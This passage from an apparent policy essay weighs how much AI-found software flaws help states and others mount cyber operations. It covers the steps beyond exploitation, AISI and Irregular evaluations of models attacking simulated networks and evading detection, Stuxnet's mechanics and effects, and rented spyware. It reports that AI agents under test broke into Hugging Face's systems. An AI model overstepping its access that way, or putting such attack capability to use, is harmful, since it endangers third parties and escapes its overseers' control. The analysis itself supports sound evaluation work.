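The number of weeks deserves little confidence. Five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the probabilities, and the cost to the developer of delaying a release was an assumption. But early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95% of runs when the estimates were varied. For a stockpile holder, this means P can change abruptly when a company in another country decides who gets its next model. The holder may learn of the decision only when the vulnerabilities in its stockpile start to disappear.

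## The steps between finding a vulnerability and achieving an effect

The timing models treat using a flaw as a single act that produces a gain. An agency with a working Larkview exploit still has much more work to do before it can read one of the port authority's cargo records, and more again before it can stop one of the port's cranes. Much of that work doesn't involve software flaws, so a bigger stockpile doesn't shorten it.

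### From the exploit to the port

An operation needs a target, and *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) describes the military staff, called "targeteers", who nominate targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and make sure that an operation won't interfere with another one in the same network. Even a technically flawless operation can fail to achieve its aim if the target is badly chosen. Smeets gives the hypothetical example of US Cyber Command wiping an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy.

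The agency then has to learn how the target's network is arranged. The Larkview exploit is useless if the port authority has switched to another program, and the cargo records may be on a server that no Larkview user can reach. Some agencies prepare for this long before they have a particular target. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, keeps a database of computers belonging to engineers and administrators who run networks around the world, because they have such broad access. GCHQ broke into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company whose customers included the European Commission, in stages during 2010 and 2011, and reached the core of the company's systems only at the end.

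The exploit also has to work on the exact versions the target runs, and a failed attempt may crash the program and lead somebody to investigate. Laboratory success can be misleading. In a test that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's script engine and used it to run code. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

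To deliver the exploit, the agency needs email accounts, web addresses and servers that nobody can trace back to it. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on such infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Some organisations run operations solely to take over other people's web servers, which they can then use to launch further operations. Reaching a machine with no internet connection may require a person on site, as it did with Stuxnet.

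The exploit gives the agency access to one clerk's computer, and its operators then have to reach their target machines without being noticed. If the port's staff do notice, they can cancel the stolen passwords, patch the flaws and remove the malware, as the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer points out in Lawfare. A saboteur only has to stay undetected until the damage is done, while a spy has to do so for months.

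The payload has to suit the target. Code that copies files or erases disks will work in most offices, but stopping a port crane requires knowledge of its controllers and of what the port's engineers will do when they see something go wrong. In December 2016 the Russian group Sandworm blacked out parts of Ukraine with malware that got past the protective equipment at an electrical substation. Sandworm used a flaw in Siemens relays that was already public, but it still needed to understand how a substation works.

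Testing is difficult because the agency usually can't try the payload on the actual target. Smeets quotes Dan Geer, the security expert who once proposed cornering the market in flaws, as saying that finding an exploitable flaw is easier than knowing what a tool will encounter and how to handle it. Armed forces rehearse on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for training and testing. A range helps only as far as it resembles the target, so any mistakes made in learning the target's configuration also make the tests less reliable.

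The agency also needs legal authority. When Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony in 2016 to disrupt the Islamic State's use of the internet, its lawyers helped specify the notification plan, the mission checklist and the authorisation process. Malware that spreads by itself is harder to approve because it is hard to recall once released.

Finally, somebody has to judge the result. Technical analysts process what the operation collected, and other analysts need to know the country, the culture and the organisation well enough to predict how people there will react. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that past operations often look messier and less successful up close than they did in the press. An agency that relies on its own enthusiastic operators to judge an operation could also overestimate its success.

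### What a cyber force needs

Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* (2022) groups these requirements under five headings: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. By the time he wrote it, more than 40 states had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, but far fewer actively conduct operations. Nakayama's (2023) review of the book lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as Smeets's examples of those that do.

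Smeets considers people the most important requirement, including linguists, lawyers, strategists and the support staff who register accounts and buy tools, as well as hackers. He thinks outsiders exaggerate the importance of zero-days, and he cites Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, who told a conference that on any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without them. Publicly known flaws can be nearly as useful when patching is slow. According to Smeets, makers of industrial control systems took 150 days on average to produce a patch, and their customers then took longer to install it.

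On this account, an AI system that finds thousands of flaws adds to one of the five resources, and perhaps the one a mature agency is least short of. An agency with 40 good exploits and ten trained teams won't run more operations if it gets 4,000 exploits. An agency gains more if it has the teams but keeps losing its exploits to patches.

A discussion of the book in Lawfare points out that states are already very well organised for some tasks, including espionage, and may instead lag in doctrine, meaning settled principles for using hacking to reach national goals. If so, they lack something that a government can't buy. Another review, American University's *No Shortcuts*, warns under the fifth heading that an organisation that mixes spying with military operations raises the risk of exposure, and that other states may take its spying for preparation to attack.

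Smeets's list also describes what a careful state needs, and some attackers aren't careful. Ransomware gangs break into many companies quickly, encrypt what they find and move on, with little need for linguists or lawyers. Other evidence supports Smeets. A GCHQ interviewee in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* described recent attacks on software suppliers in which the attackers seemed to have relied on AI to write the code. Defenders caught and stopped them quickly because the attackers didn't know the field well enough. But those attackers used the AI models of their day, and the amount of expertise a model can supply has changed quickly.

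### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that increasing a cyber operation's speed, the intensity of its effects, or the attacker's control over what happens tends to reduce the other two.

The port shows why this might be so. If the agency hurries, it learns less about the network and is more likely to set off an alarm or break something by accident. If it wipes every computer instead of copying a few files, the effect is larger, but everybody notices and the agency loses its access. If it wants tight control, it has to study the network slowly and do little.

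Maschmeyer based the argument on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including five major disruptive operations by Russia. In *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, published by the Modern War Institute, he concluded that such operations will have modest strategic value. Five operations by one country against one neighbour can illustrate a trade-off, but they can't establish how severe it is for a more skilful attacker. All five also took place before AI models could do much of the work in such operations.

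Jason Healey objected in Lawfare in 2022 that the argument for limited usefulness ignored several key factors. His 2026 article on AI and vulnerability includes a good test of that argument, the SQL Slammer worm, which carried no payload and only flooded networks with its own scanning. It reached more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes because nearly every computer had the same flaws. Healey cites an estimate that worms of this kind cost over $250 billion, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. They spread fast and had large effects, but their creators had almost no control over them. This fits Maschmeyer's pattern, but it also means that an attacker who doesn't mind whom it hits loses little by giving up control. Healey agrees with Maschmeyer about the opposite case, in which an intelligence service wants particular information from a well-defended target.

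In his reply, also in Lawfare, Maschmeyer argued that cyber operations become less effective as their goals become more important and more urgent. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, a persistent flaw is best saved for a crisis, but that is when an agency will have the least time to study its target, so it would have to do that work well in advance.

AI's effect on the trade-off depends on why operations are slow. Maschmeyer attributes the slowness to the time hackers need to learn how a system works and find its weaknesses. AI can shorten that, and an agency that learns a network in a day instead of a month gets the same control sooner. Rushing would still reduce its control, but from a better starting point. According to an article in War on the Rocks, however, Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours because it inherited the NSA's patient habits and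 keeps authority too high up. An AI model can't change those habits or move that authority lower down.

### How much time a faster exploit saves

An invented schedule for the port operation puts the two explanations side by side.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target and getting initial approval | 30 |
| Learning the network | 60 |
| Building the exploit | 22 |
| Setting up delivery | 14 |
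| Building and testing the payload | 60 |
| Final legal approval | 14 |
| Total | 200 |

The 22 days are RAND's median for turning a flaw into an exploit. If a step takes t days out of a total of T, and AI does it k times as fast, then

new total = T − t + t/k

If AI builds the exploit in one day, the operation still takes 179 days, about 10% less. If AI also speeds up learning the network, delivery and the payload fourfold, the total drops to about 79 days, 44 of which go to the two approval steps. So AI's effect on a holder's operations depends less on exploits than on whether the models can do the other technical steps, which researchers have begun to test.

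### AI attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

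AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version succeeded three fewer times in ten attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

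| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

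In the first two networks, AISI gave the models a foothold inside, so the tests skipped delivery. Nobody was defending the networks, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alert. A real attacker does. With no penalty for failure, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

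chance of success before detection = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a p = 0.3 chance of success and each failed attempt has a d = 0.5 chance of being detected, the attacker gets in before detection 46% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. Raising p to 0.6 increases this to 75%. The formula assumes that successful attempts raise no alarm, so it overstates the attacker's chances. It also shows why a model's reliability matters far more on a monitored network than on AISI's early ones.

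Skill on these networks is spreading to models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts their lag behind frontier models at about seven months on the simulated networks, longer than on AISI's narrower hacking tasks. AISI considers the seven-month estimate weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on and can't tell whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

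### A network with stronger defences

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company with much better security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to find their own route to administrator control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models did so in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be a large increase from 3 in 10 against an easier network in April.

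A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it clashed with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, though a state with its own model, or a cooperative developer, could do the same.

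Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A holder could therefore expect better results against targets like the port authority than against targets like a defence ministry.

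In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. But on exercises in evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Neither solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evasion exercises are short and self-contained, so the scores don't measure the chance of getting past a real security team. The lack of improvement in evasion is more informative, because everything else Irregular measured went up. If this pattern holds for later models, AI is making attackers faster and more numerous without making them much harder to detect.

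Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model counts as "Critical" if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Because either ability is enough, OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical is not by itself a finding that Astra can carry out every step from finding a vulnerability to achieving an effect.

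There has also been one unplanned test outside a simulation, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI has since required isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and broader monitoring for its work on Astra and its other hacking-capable models. The incident is good evidence that agents can enter a working company's network that nobody has prepared for them, but poor evidence about the later steps, because the agents weren't carrying out a government's plan and the break-in soon became public.

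### Attackers who don't need new flaws

AI has made software flaws easier to find, but Jay Gazlay of the cyber-defence agency CISA said in late October 2026 that most attackers hadn't changed their methods. They "are still just walking in by the tools they know how to use", he told a conference, and do so in critical infrastructure every day. This suggests that a shortage of flaws wasn't holding most attackers back. MeriTalk reports that Gazlay didn't doubt the models' ability. His own team had used one to turn a minor flaw that could only disrupt a service into one that let an attacker run code remotely.

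Gazlay's view that most flaws can be ignored follows from the steps needed to exploit a flaw after finding it. A serious flaw in a system that only employees can reach may matter less than a milder one in a system facing the internet, because an attacker has to get inside before using it. He wants proof that someone can exploit a flaw, and information on which systems it affects, before telling anyone to patch. The holder of a stockpile faces the same limits, since most of its thousands of flaws would be in programs that no target runs or in places that no attacker can reach.

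British figures support the same conclusion. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Attackers exploited applications open to the public, sent deceptive emails, misused genuine accounts or exploited remote-access services. Two of those routes can involve a zero-day, so the figure doesn't show that unknown flaws are unimportant. Gazlay and the NCSC can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a careful agency with a good zero-day would try hard to avoid detection.

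AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. A stockpile holder with the same goals as other attackers gains little strategic advantage from speed alone, because the others are getting faster too.

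### What spying, disruption and damage each require

An intelligence agency already has most of the organisation that spying needs. The NSA or GCHQ has the linguists, lawyers, hidden servers and databases of likely targets, so better AI could let it work on many more targets with roughly the staff it has. Models can probably help to read the stolen cargo records as well. The agency would then be limited by the need to stay hidden, where the tests show the least progress, and by the need to find officials who have time to act on what it learns. A developer that acquired a stockpile would have to build nearly all of this organisation or borrow it, most easily from a government.

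Mass disruption requires the least beyond the vulnerability itself. A small team with one flaw in very common software could do enormous harm without studying anyone's network, as SQL Slammer did with no payload, and AI now supplies much of the skill the team would once have had to recruit. In this case, a stockpile could come close to giving power to a holder with almost no organisation behind it. But the team would have little control over where the damage spread, and its own country would run the same software. A state would usually also need someone who could turn the disruption into a demand that another government would accept, whereas criminals can ask for money.

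Physical damage is the hardest effect to achieve. The holder needs engineers who understand the particular equipment, a realistic copy to test on, someone who can reach isolated machines, and leaders willing to approve an act that the victim may treat as an armed attack. AI has made it easier to get through the office network that leads to the equipment, and the newer Mythos Preview finished a simulated industrial attack in 3 of 10 tries. That simulation had only seven steps and was much simpler than a real plant, which has its own quirks and safety systems. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, operations against physical machinery are likely to be among the areas where human skill still gives an advantage once both sides have comparable AI. A holder that hasn't already trained people with these skills would need years to do so, and having more zero-days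 wouldn't shorten that time.

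## What Stuxnet achieved and what it required

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of states using secret software flaws to break machinery. It targeted Natanz, the Iranian plant that enriches uranium for reactors and could supply material for a bomb if the uranium were enriched further. Researchers generally attribute the operation to the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially admitted it, so outsiders have reconstructed it from the code, international inspectors' reports and officials who spoke to journalists.

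### How the weapon worked

Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups called cascades. In the 2000s Iran relied on the IR-1, a model derived from a European design from around 1970. These machines broke constantly. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-system specialist Ralph Langner explains that Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they failed and by fitting valves that isolated a failing machine while the rest of the cascade kept running.

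Small industrial computers called controllers operated the valves and motors. The controllers had no internet connection, but engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers, using software from the German company Siemens. Malware that reached one of those Windows computers could pass into the controllers.

Stuxnet's makers tried two methods of sabotage. When a rare combination of conditions occurred in the plant, the version in use by 2007 recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators' screens and alarms indicated nothing unusual. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the rising pressure strained the spinning rotors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this attack affected six of the 18 cascades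 in a section of the plant. Langner found that the code monitored the machines closely and stopped before the gas could solidify. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and given Iran's engineers an obvious event to investigate.

The version that appeared in 2009 changed the speed of the motors instead. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it first checked that it had reached its target by looking for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 motor-speed regulators from either of two makers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. It then watched for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were turning between 807 and 1,210 times a second. On any other network, it spread without affecting the machinery.

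If everything matched, Stuxnet raised the rotors' speed to 1,410 turns a second, about a third above normal, for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes and made them pass through speeds at which they vibrate and may crack. Then the cycle began again. This version suspended the controller's normal program, and any display that took its figures from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed. It did not replay recorded readings, although many accounts claim that it did.

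If Stuxnet had infected a controller at the start of July 2009, it would have run about nine attacks by the middle of the following February, totaling less than five hours of abnormal running. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Breaking all the centrifuges at once would have gained little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 and had another 5,000 ready.

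### Four zero-days, two of them already in other hands

Symantec counted four Windows zero-days in Stuxnet. Two helped it spread, one through USB sticks and one through the Windows print service. The other two gave it more control over a computer it had already entered. It also used a two-year-old flaw that Microsoft had patched.

Other people also knew about the two flaws that helped Stuxnet spread. A variant of the criminal program Zlob used the USB flaw in November 2008. A security magazine published details of the printing flaw in April 2009, two months before the date of the earliest Stuxnet sample in the dossier. Microsoft fixed both only after researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The attackers could keep using the flaws because nobody had got the information to the right engineers at Microsoft.

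Stuxnet's best-known exploit, the USB zero-day, probably did not cause the damage that led Iran to remove about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran had removed them by February 2010, and the first known version to use the exploit dates from March. Unless an earlier version with that exploit remains undiscovered, the attackers got into Natanz without it.

The 2007 version of Stuxnet spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software, according to *Stuxnet 0.5* by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. Somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or pass on a USB stick with such a file. Langner infers that the attackers later lost that direct route, perhaps because they could no longer reach the right people, and added self-spreading code and Windows exploits to compensate. The exploits made Stuxnet easier to detect than the 2007 version, which had looked much like an ordinary, perhaps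 pirated, Siemens project.

Stuxnet attacked the controllers through features that Siemens had designed, such as their ability to accept new instructions, and used no zero-days against them. Langner considers such weaknesses more useful to an attacker than bugs, because a maker cannot remove them with a quick patch. At this stage, an attacker with thousands of undisclosed bugs would have no advantage over one with a good Siemens engineer.

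### What it needed besides zero-days

The attackers had to know which valves and sensors served which cascade, how to mislead the pressure regulators, and how far they could strain a rotor. Engineers often pass on this kind of knowledge without writing it down. Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that gathering it takes human spies, which is expensive and risky, and that intelligence was Stuxnet's main expense.

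Langner argues that the code was too complicated to have worked without thorough testing. He adds that the attackers must have tested it on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in speed and pressure. Very few organisations could build such a cascade. Even a tested payload could stop working without being discovered. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the valve attack useless.

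Later versions of Stuxnet carried digital signatures made with certificates stolen from two companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that they would pass as trustworthy software. Symantec noted that the companies were close to each other and suggested that a thief might have physically entered both premises. The attackers reached the plant by infecting outside contractors, who then carried their laptops and USB sticks inside.

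Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months to build Stuxnet, not counting managers and testers. That estimate covers a development cycle but not the rest of the campaign. McDonald and colleagues later found evidence that development had begun by November 2005, two years before Stuxnet's earliest known use and more than four years before its discovery.

Published estimates of Stuxnet's cost vary widely. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, doubts a reported figure of a billion dollars. A reader's comment on his post cites an estimate of $20 million in 2005 dollars from the security researcher Costin Raiu, formerly of Kaspersky. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*, suggests that each of the four zero-days might have sold for $100,000. At that price, all four would have cost $400,000, which is 2% of Raiu's estimate and 0.04% of the billion-dollar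 figure. An AI system that supplied the exploits for free would therefore have saved the attackers very little money.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, mostly in skilled labour on both sides. But she also finds that both sides probably valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what they spent. On those figures, cost would not have stopped either government. The scarce resource was an organisation that combined spies, hackers and centrifuge engineers, which fits Horowitz's distinction between the money and the organisational change that an innovation requires.

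The political scientist Brandon Valeriano (2017) objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Natanz was isolated and well protected, and its cheap security measures made an enormous operation necessary. An ordinary factory would cost less to attack, so Stuxnet's cost is a poor guide to the cost of sabotage in general.

### A thousand centrifuges

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months. In November 2009 there were 8,692, a record at the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By 18 February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged that these machines had broken, that there were too many for the IR-1 centrifuge's usual failure rate to explain, and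 that Stuxnet might be the cause.

Iran's own statements support the view that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz. Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in late 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. That timing matches the 2009 version of Stuxnet. President Ahmadinejad also admitted in 2010 that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

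This makes Stuxnet the most likely cause but doesn't prove it. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that another fault could in theory explain the losses. The 2007 attack is even harder to assess, because nobody has published evidence that it broke any machines.

### How much it delayed Iran

The Institute for Science and International Security, where Albright worked, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the expansion of Natanz in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, according to Iran Times. It also suggested that the loss of centrifuges might matter more than it seemed, because Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost an estimated 1,000 in routine operation, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing another 1,000 would have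 used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes further and calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She found in the inspectors' data that the number of working centrifuges grew after the attack. She allows that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet, but sees no setback, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* She thinks Iran may even have benefited, because it learned to protect its plants while the rest of the world relaxed, believing the programme was in trouble.

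| Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Barzashka | No visible setback |
| Slayton | Less than three months |
| US officials, as cited in the Inquiries Journal article *Stuxnet* | 18 months to two years |
| Langner | About two years |

Part of this disagreement comes from what each estimate measures. Barzashka compares Iran's output with its earlier output, which hides any loss that new machines made up for. An estimate of delay compares what happened with what would have happened without the attack, which nobody can observe. If Iran had been adding 350 centrifuges a month, a rate invented for illustration, replacing 1,000 would have taken about three months, close to Slayton's limit. An estimate of two years has to include other effects, such as the time engineers spent looking for faults that did not exist, or the caution that kept half of the installed machines idle. Those effects may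 well have been real, but Iran had always struggled with the IR-1, and the estimates do not separate its ordinary problems from the ones the attackers caused. The officials also had a reason to make their operation look successful.

A delay of months seems better supported than one of years. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Cato quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay as finding that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate".

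Lindsay's 2013 article *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* uses Stuxnet to argue against the idea that hacking lets weak states threaten strong ones. He argues that Stuxnet was a strong state's weapon, and that it was so complicated that it added only modestly to the power its owners already had.

### Escape, reuse and Iran's response

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian security company, reported Stuxnet to the rest of the industry. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers had infected directly between June 2009 and May 2010.

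A popular account blames a programming error that let the worm jump from a controller at Natanz to an engineer's laptop and then onto the internet. Langner rejects it because an infected controller held only the payload, without the code needed to infect a computer. He thinks that contractors carried the worm to their other customers, and that remote connections between trusted networks took it abroad. The attackers must have expected some of this, since each infected computer that could go online reported back to their servers. The documentary film *Zero Days* includes the accusation that Israel exposed the weapon by using it too aggressively, according to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*

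Stuxnet's zero-days did not last long after it was discovered. The USB flaw became public about three and a half months after the first known Stuxnet version to use it, and Microsoft patched it in August 2010, some seven weeks after VirusBlokAda's report. A zero-day inside a program that copies itself onto 100,000 machines has very little stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, however well the payload is hidden. The attackers could not recall the program. They could stop releasing new versions, but the code already in a controller would keep running until an engineer reloaded the controller from a clean computer.

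The infections outside Natanz seem to have damaged no machinery because the payload looked for such a specific plant, but they made the code available to anyone who wanted to study it. In October 2011 researchers in Budapest reported Duqu, which shared much of Stuxnet's code but was built for spying. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere (2012) concluded in *W32.Duqu* that Duqu's writers were either the same people who wrote Stuxnet or others with access to its source code. Duqu therefore looks more like the holders of that source code reusing their own work than a rival copying it.

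Langner worried more about Stuxnet's methods. He expected attackers everywhere to learn how to feed false readings to a control room or enter a guarded plant through its contractors, and to use these methods on power stations and chemical works, which are far more standardised than Natanz. Most of these methods do not depend on the four zero-days, so Microsoft's patches did not block them. Still, attacks that physically destroy equipment have remained rare. That is consistent with Langner's account of how much intelligence and testing Stuxnet required, although he thought attackers could reduce that work by choosing easier targets.

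Iran blocked the worm's connections to the attackers' servers in August 2010 and became more careful about its nuclear sites. It also built up its own hacking forces. The attack on Saudi Aramco came in 2012, and American officials blamed Iran for a wave of attacks on US banks' websites that began late that year. Iran might have built those forces without Stuxnet, but the operation gave it a strong reason to build them faster.

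### Time for talks, and the air strikes of 2025

Supporters of the operation can argue that its purpose was to buy time for sanctions and negotiation. Iran accepted temporary limits in November 2013 and a fuller agreement in 2015, under which it removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials had also hoped that involving Israel in the sabotage would dissuade it from bombing Iran. If Stuxnet prevented a war in 2009 or 2010, that was far more important than the loss of a thousand obsolete centrifuges.

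The dates give this argument little support. Almost four years passed between the loss of the centrifuges and the interim agreement, and Iran's uranium stock grew throughout, so a delay of a few months cannot have made the difference. Barzashka adds that a cyberattack would have gained valuable time if Iran had started making weapons-grade material, according to Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme*, but Iran was not about to do so in 2009 or 2010. The claim that Stuxnet prevented an Israeli attack is more plausible but much harder to test, because it depends on what Israeli leaders would have decided without it.

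The programme's opponents later attacked it more directly. According to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. Another explosion and a blackout hit the site the following April. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American bombers struck Natanz and Fordow while a US submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. In the following weeks, American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

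That is close to the range of estimates for Stuxnet, although the bombs did far more damage. The length of a delay depends partly on the knowledge, materials and determination that remain, and neither malware nor bombs removed those. But the bombing required control of the air over Iran, and it was part of a war in which Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. Stuxnet killed nobody, as far as is known, and Iran did not go to war over it. A weapon with a modest effect can still be the best one available to a government that wants to do some harm without open war.

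Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. On this view, the operation did not need to stop Iran by itself. It added to a long effort that also included slipping faulty components into Iran's supplies, and the two governments could decide each year whether to continue. But the effort never finished, because Iran kept replacing what it lost.

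The United States and Israel used Stuxnet to damage Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz without any company or foreign government adopting the technology. For access, they relied only on Iran having bought ordinary Windows computers and Siemens controllers years before. But the people behind Stuxnet had spent years learning about centrifuges, and some of their institutions had been working against nuclear programmes since long before the coding began. An AI developer with ten thousand Windows zero-days in 2009 could have reached the engineers' laptops at Natanz and copied their files or wiped their disks, but would not have known which commands would damage the centrifuges.

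## Spyware companies that sell zero-day access to governments

Most governments lack the spies, hackers and centrifuge engineers that the governments behind Stuxnet had, but they can rent the ability to break into a phone. The best-known supplier is NSO Group, founded in Israel in 2010. Its product, Pegasus, can read a phone's messages, track its location and switch on its microphone and camera, according to HotNews' *De la spart telefoane, la păzit secrete de stat*. Pegasus can also read encrypted messages, because it reads them on the phone after they have been decrypted.

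### What the customer buys

Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero team, call the trade "access-as-a-service". A spyware company finds or buys flaws, combines them into a chain that works on current phones, and replaces any that Apple or Google patches. The customer, usually a police force or security service, supplies a phone number and receives the phone's contents. Its licence limits how many phones it can spy on.

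A government that buys spyware may never possess the exploits it uses. In October 2026 prosecutors described the Pegasus system that Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had run under the previous government. According to Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, the manufacturer, NSO, kept "exclusive control" of the part that infected phones, and the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. By that description, NSO held the stockpile and the Polish government only rented its use. The bureau could not study the exploits, lend them to an ally or keep using them after the contract ended.

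Renting spyware also requires much less of an agency than building it. Of the five things Smeets thinks a cyber force needs, NSO supplied the exploits, the toolset and the infrastructure. The bureau needed people to choose targets and read the results, and a police force already has those.

### A zero-click exploit in use

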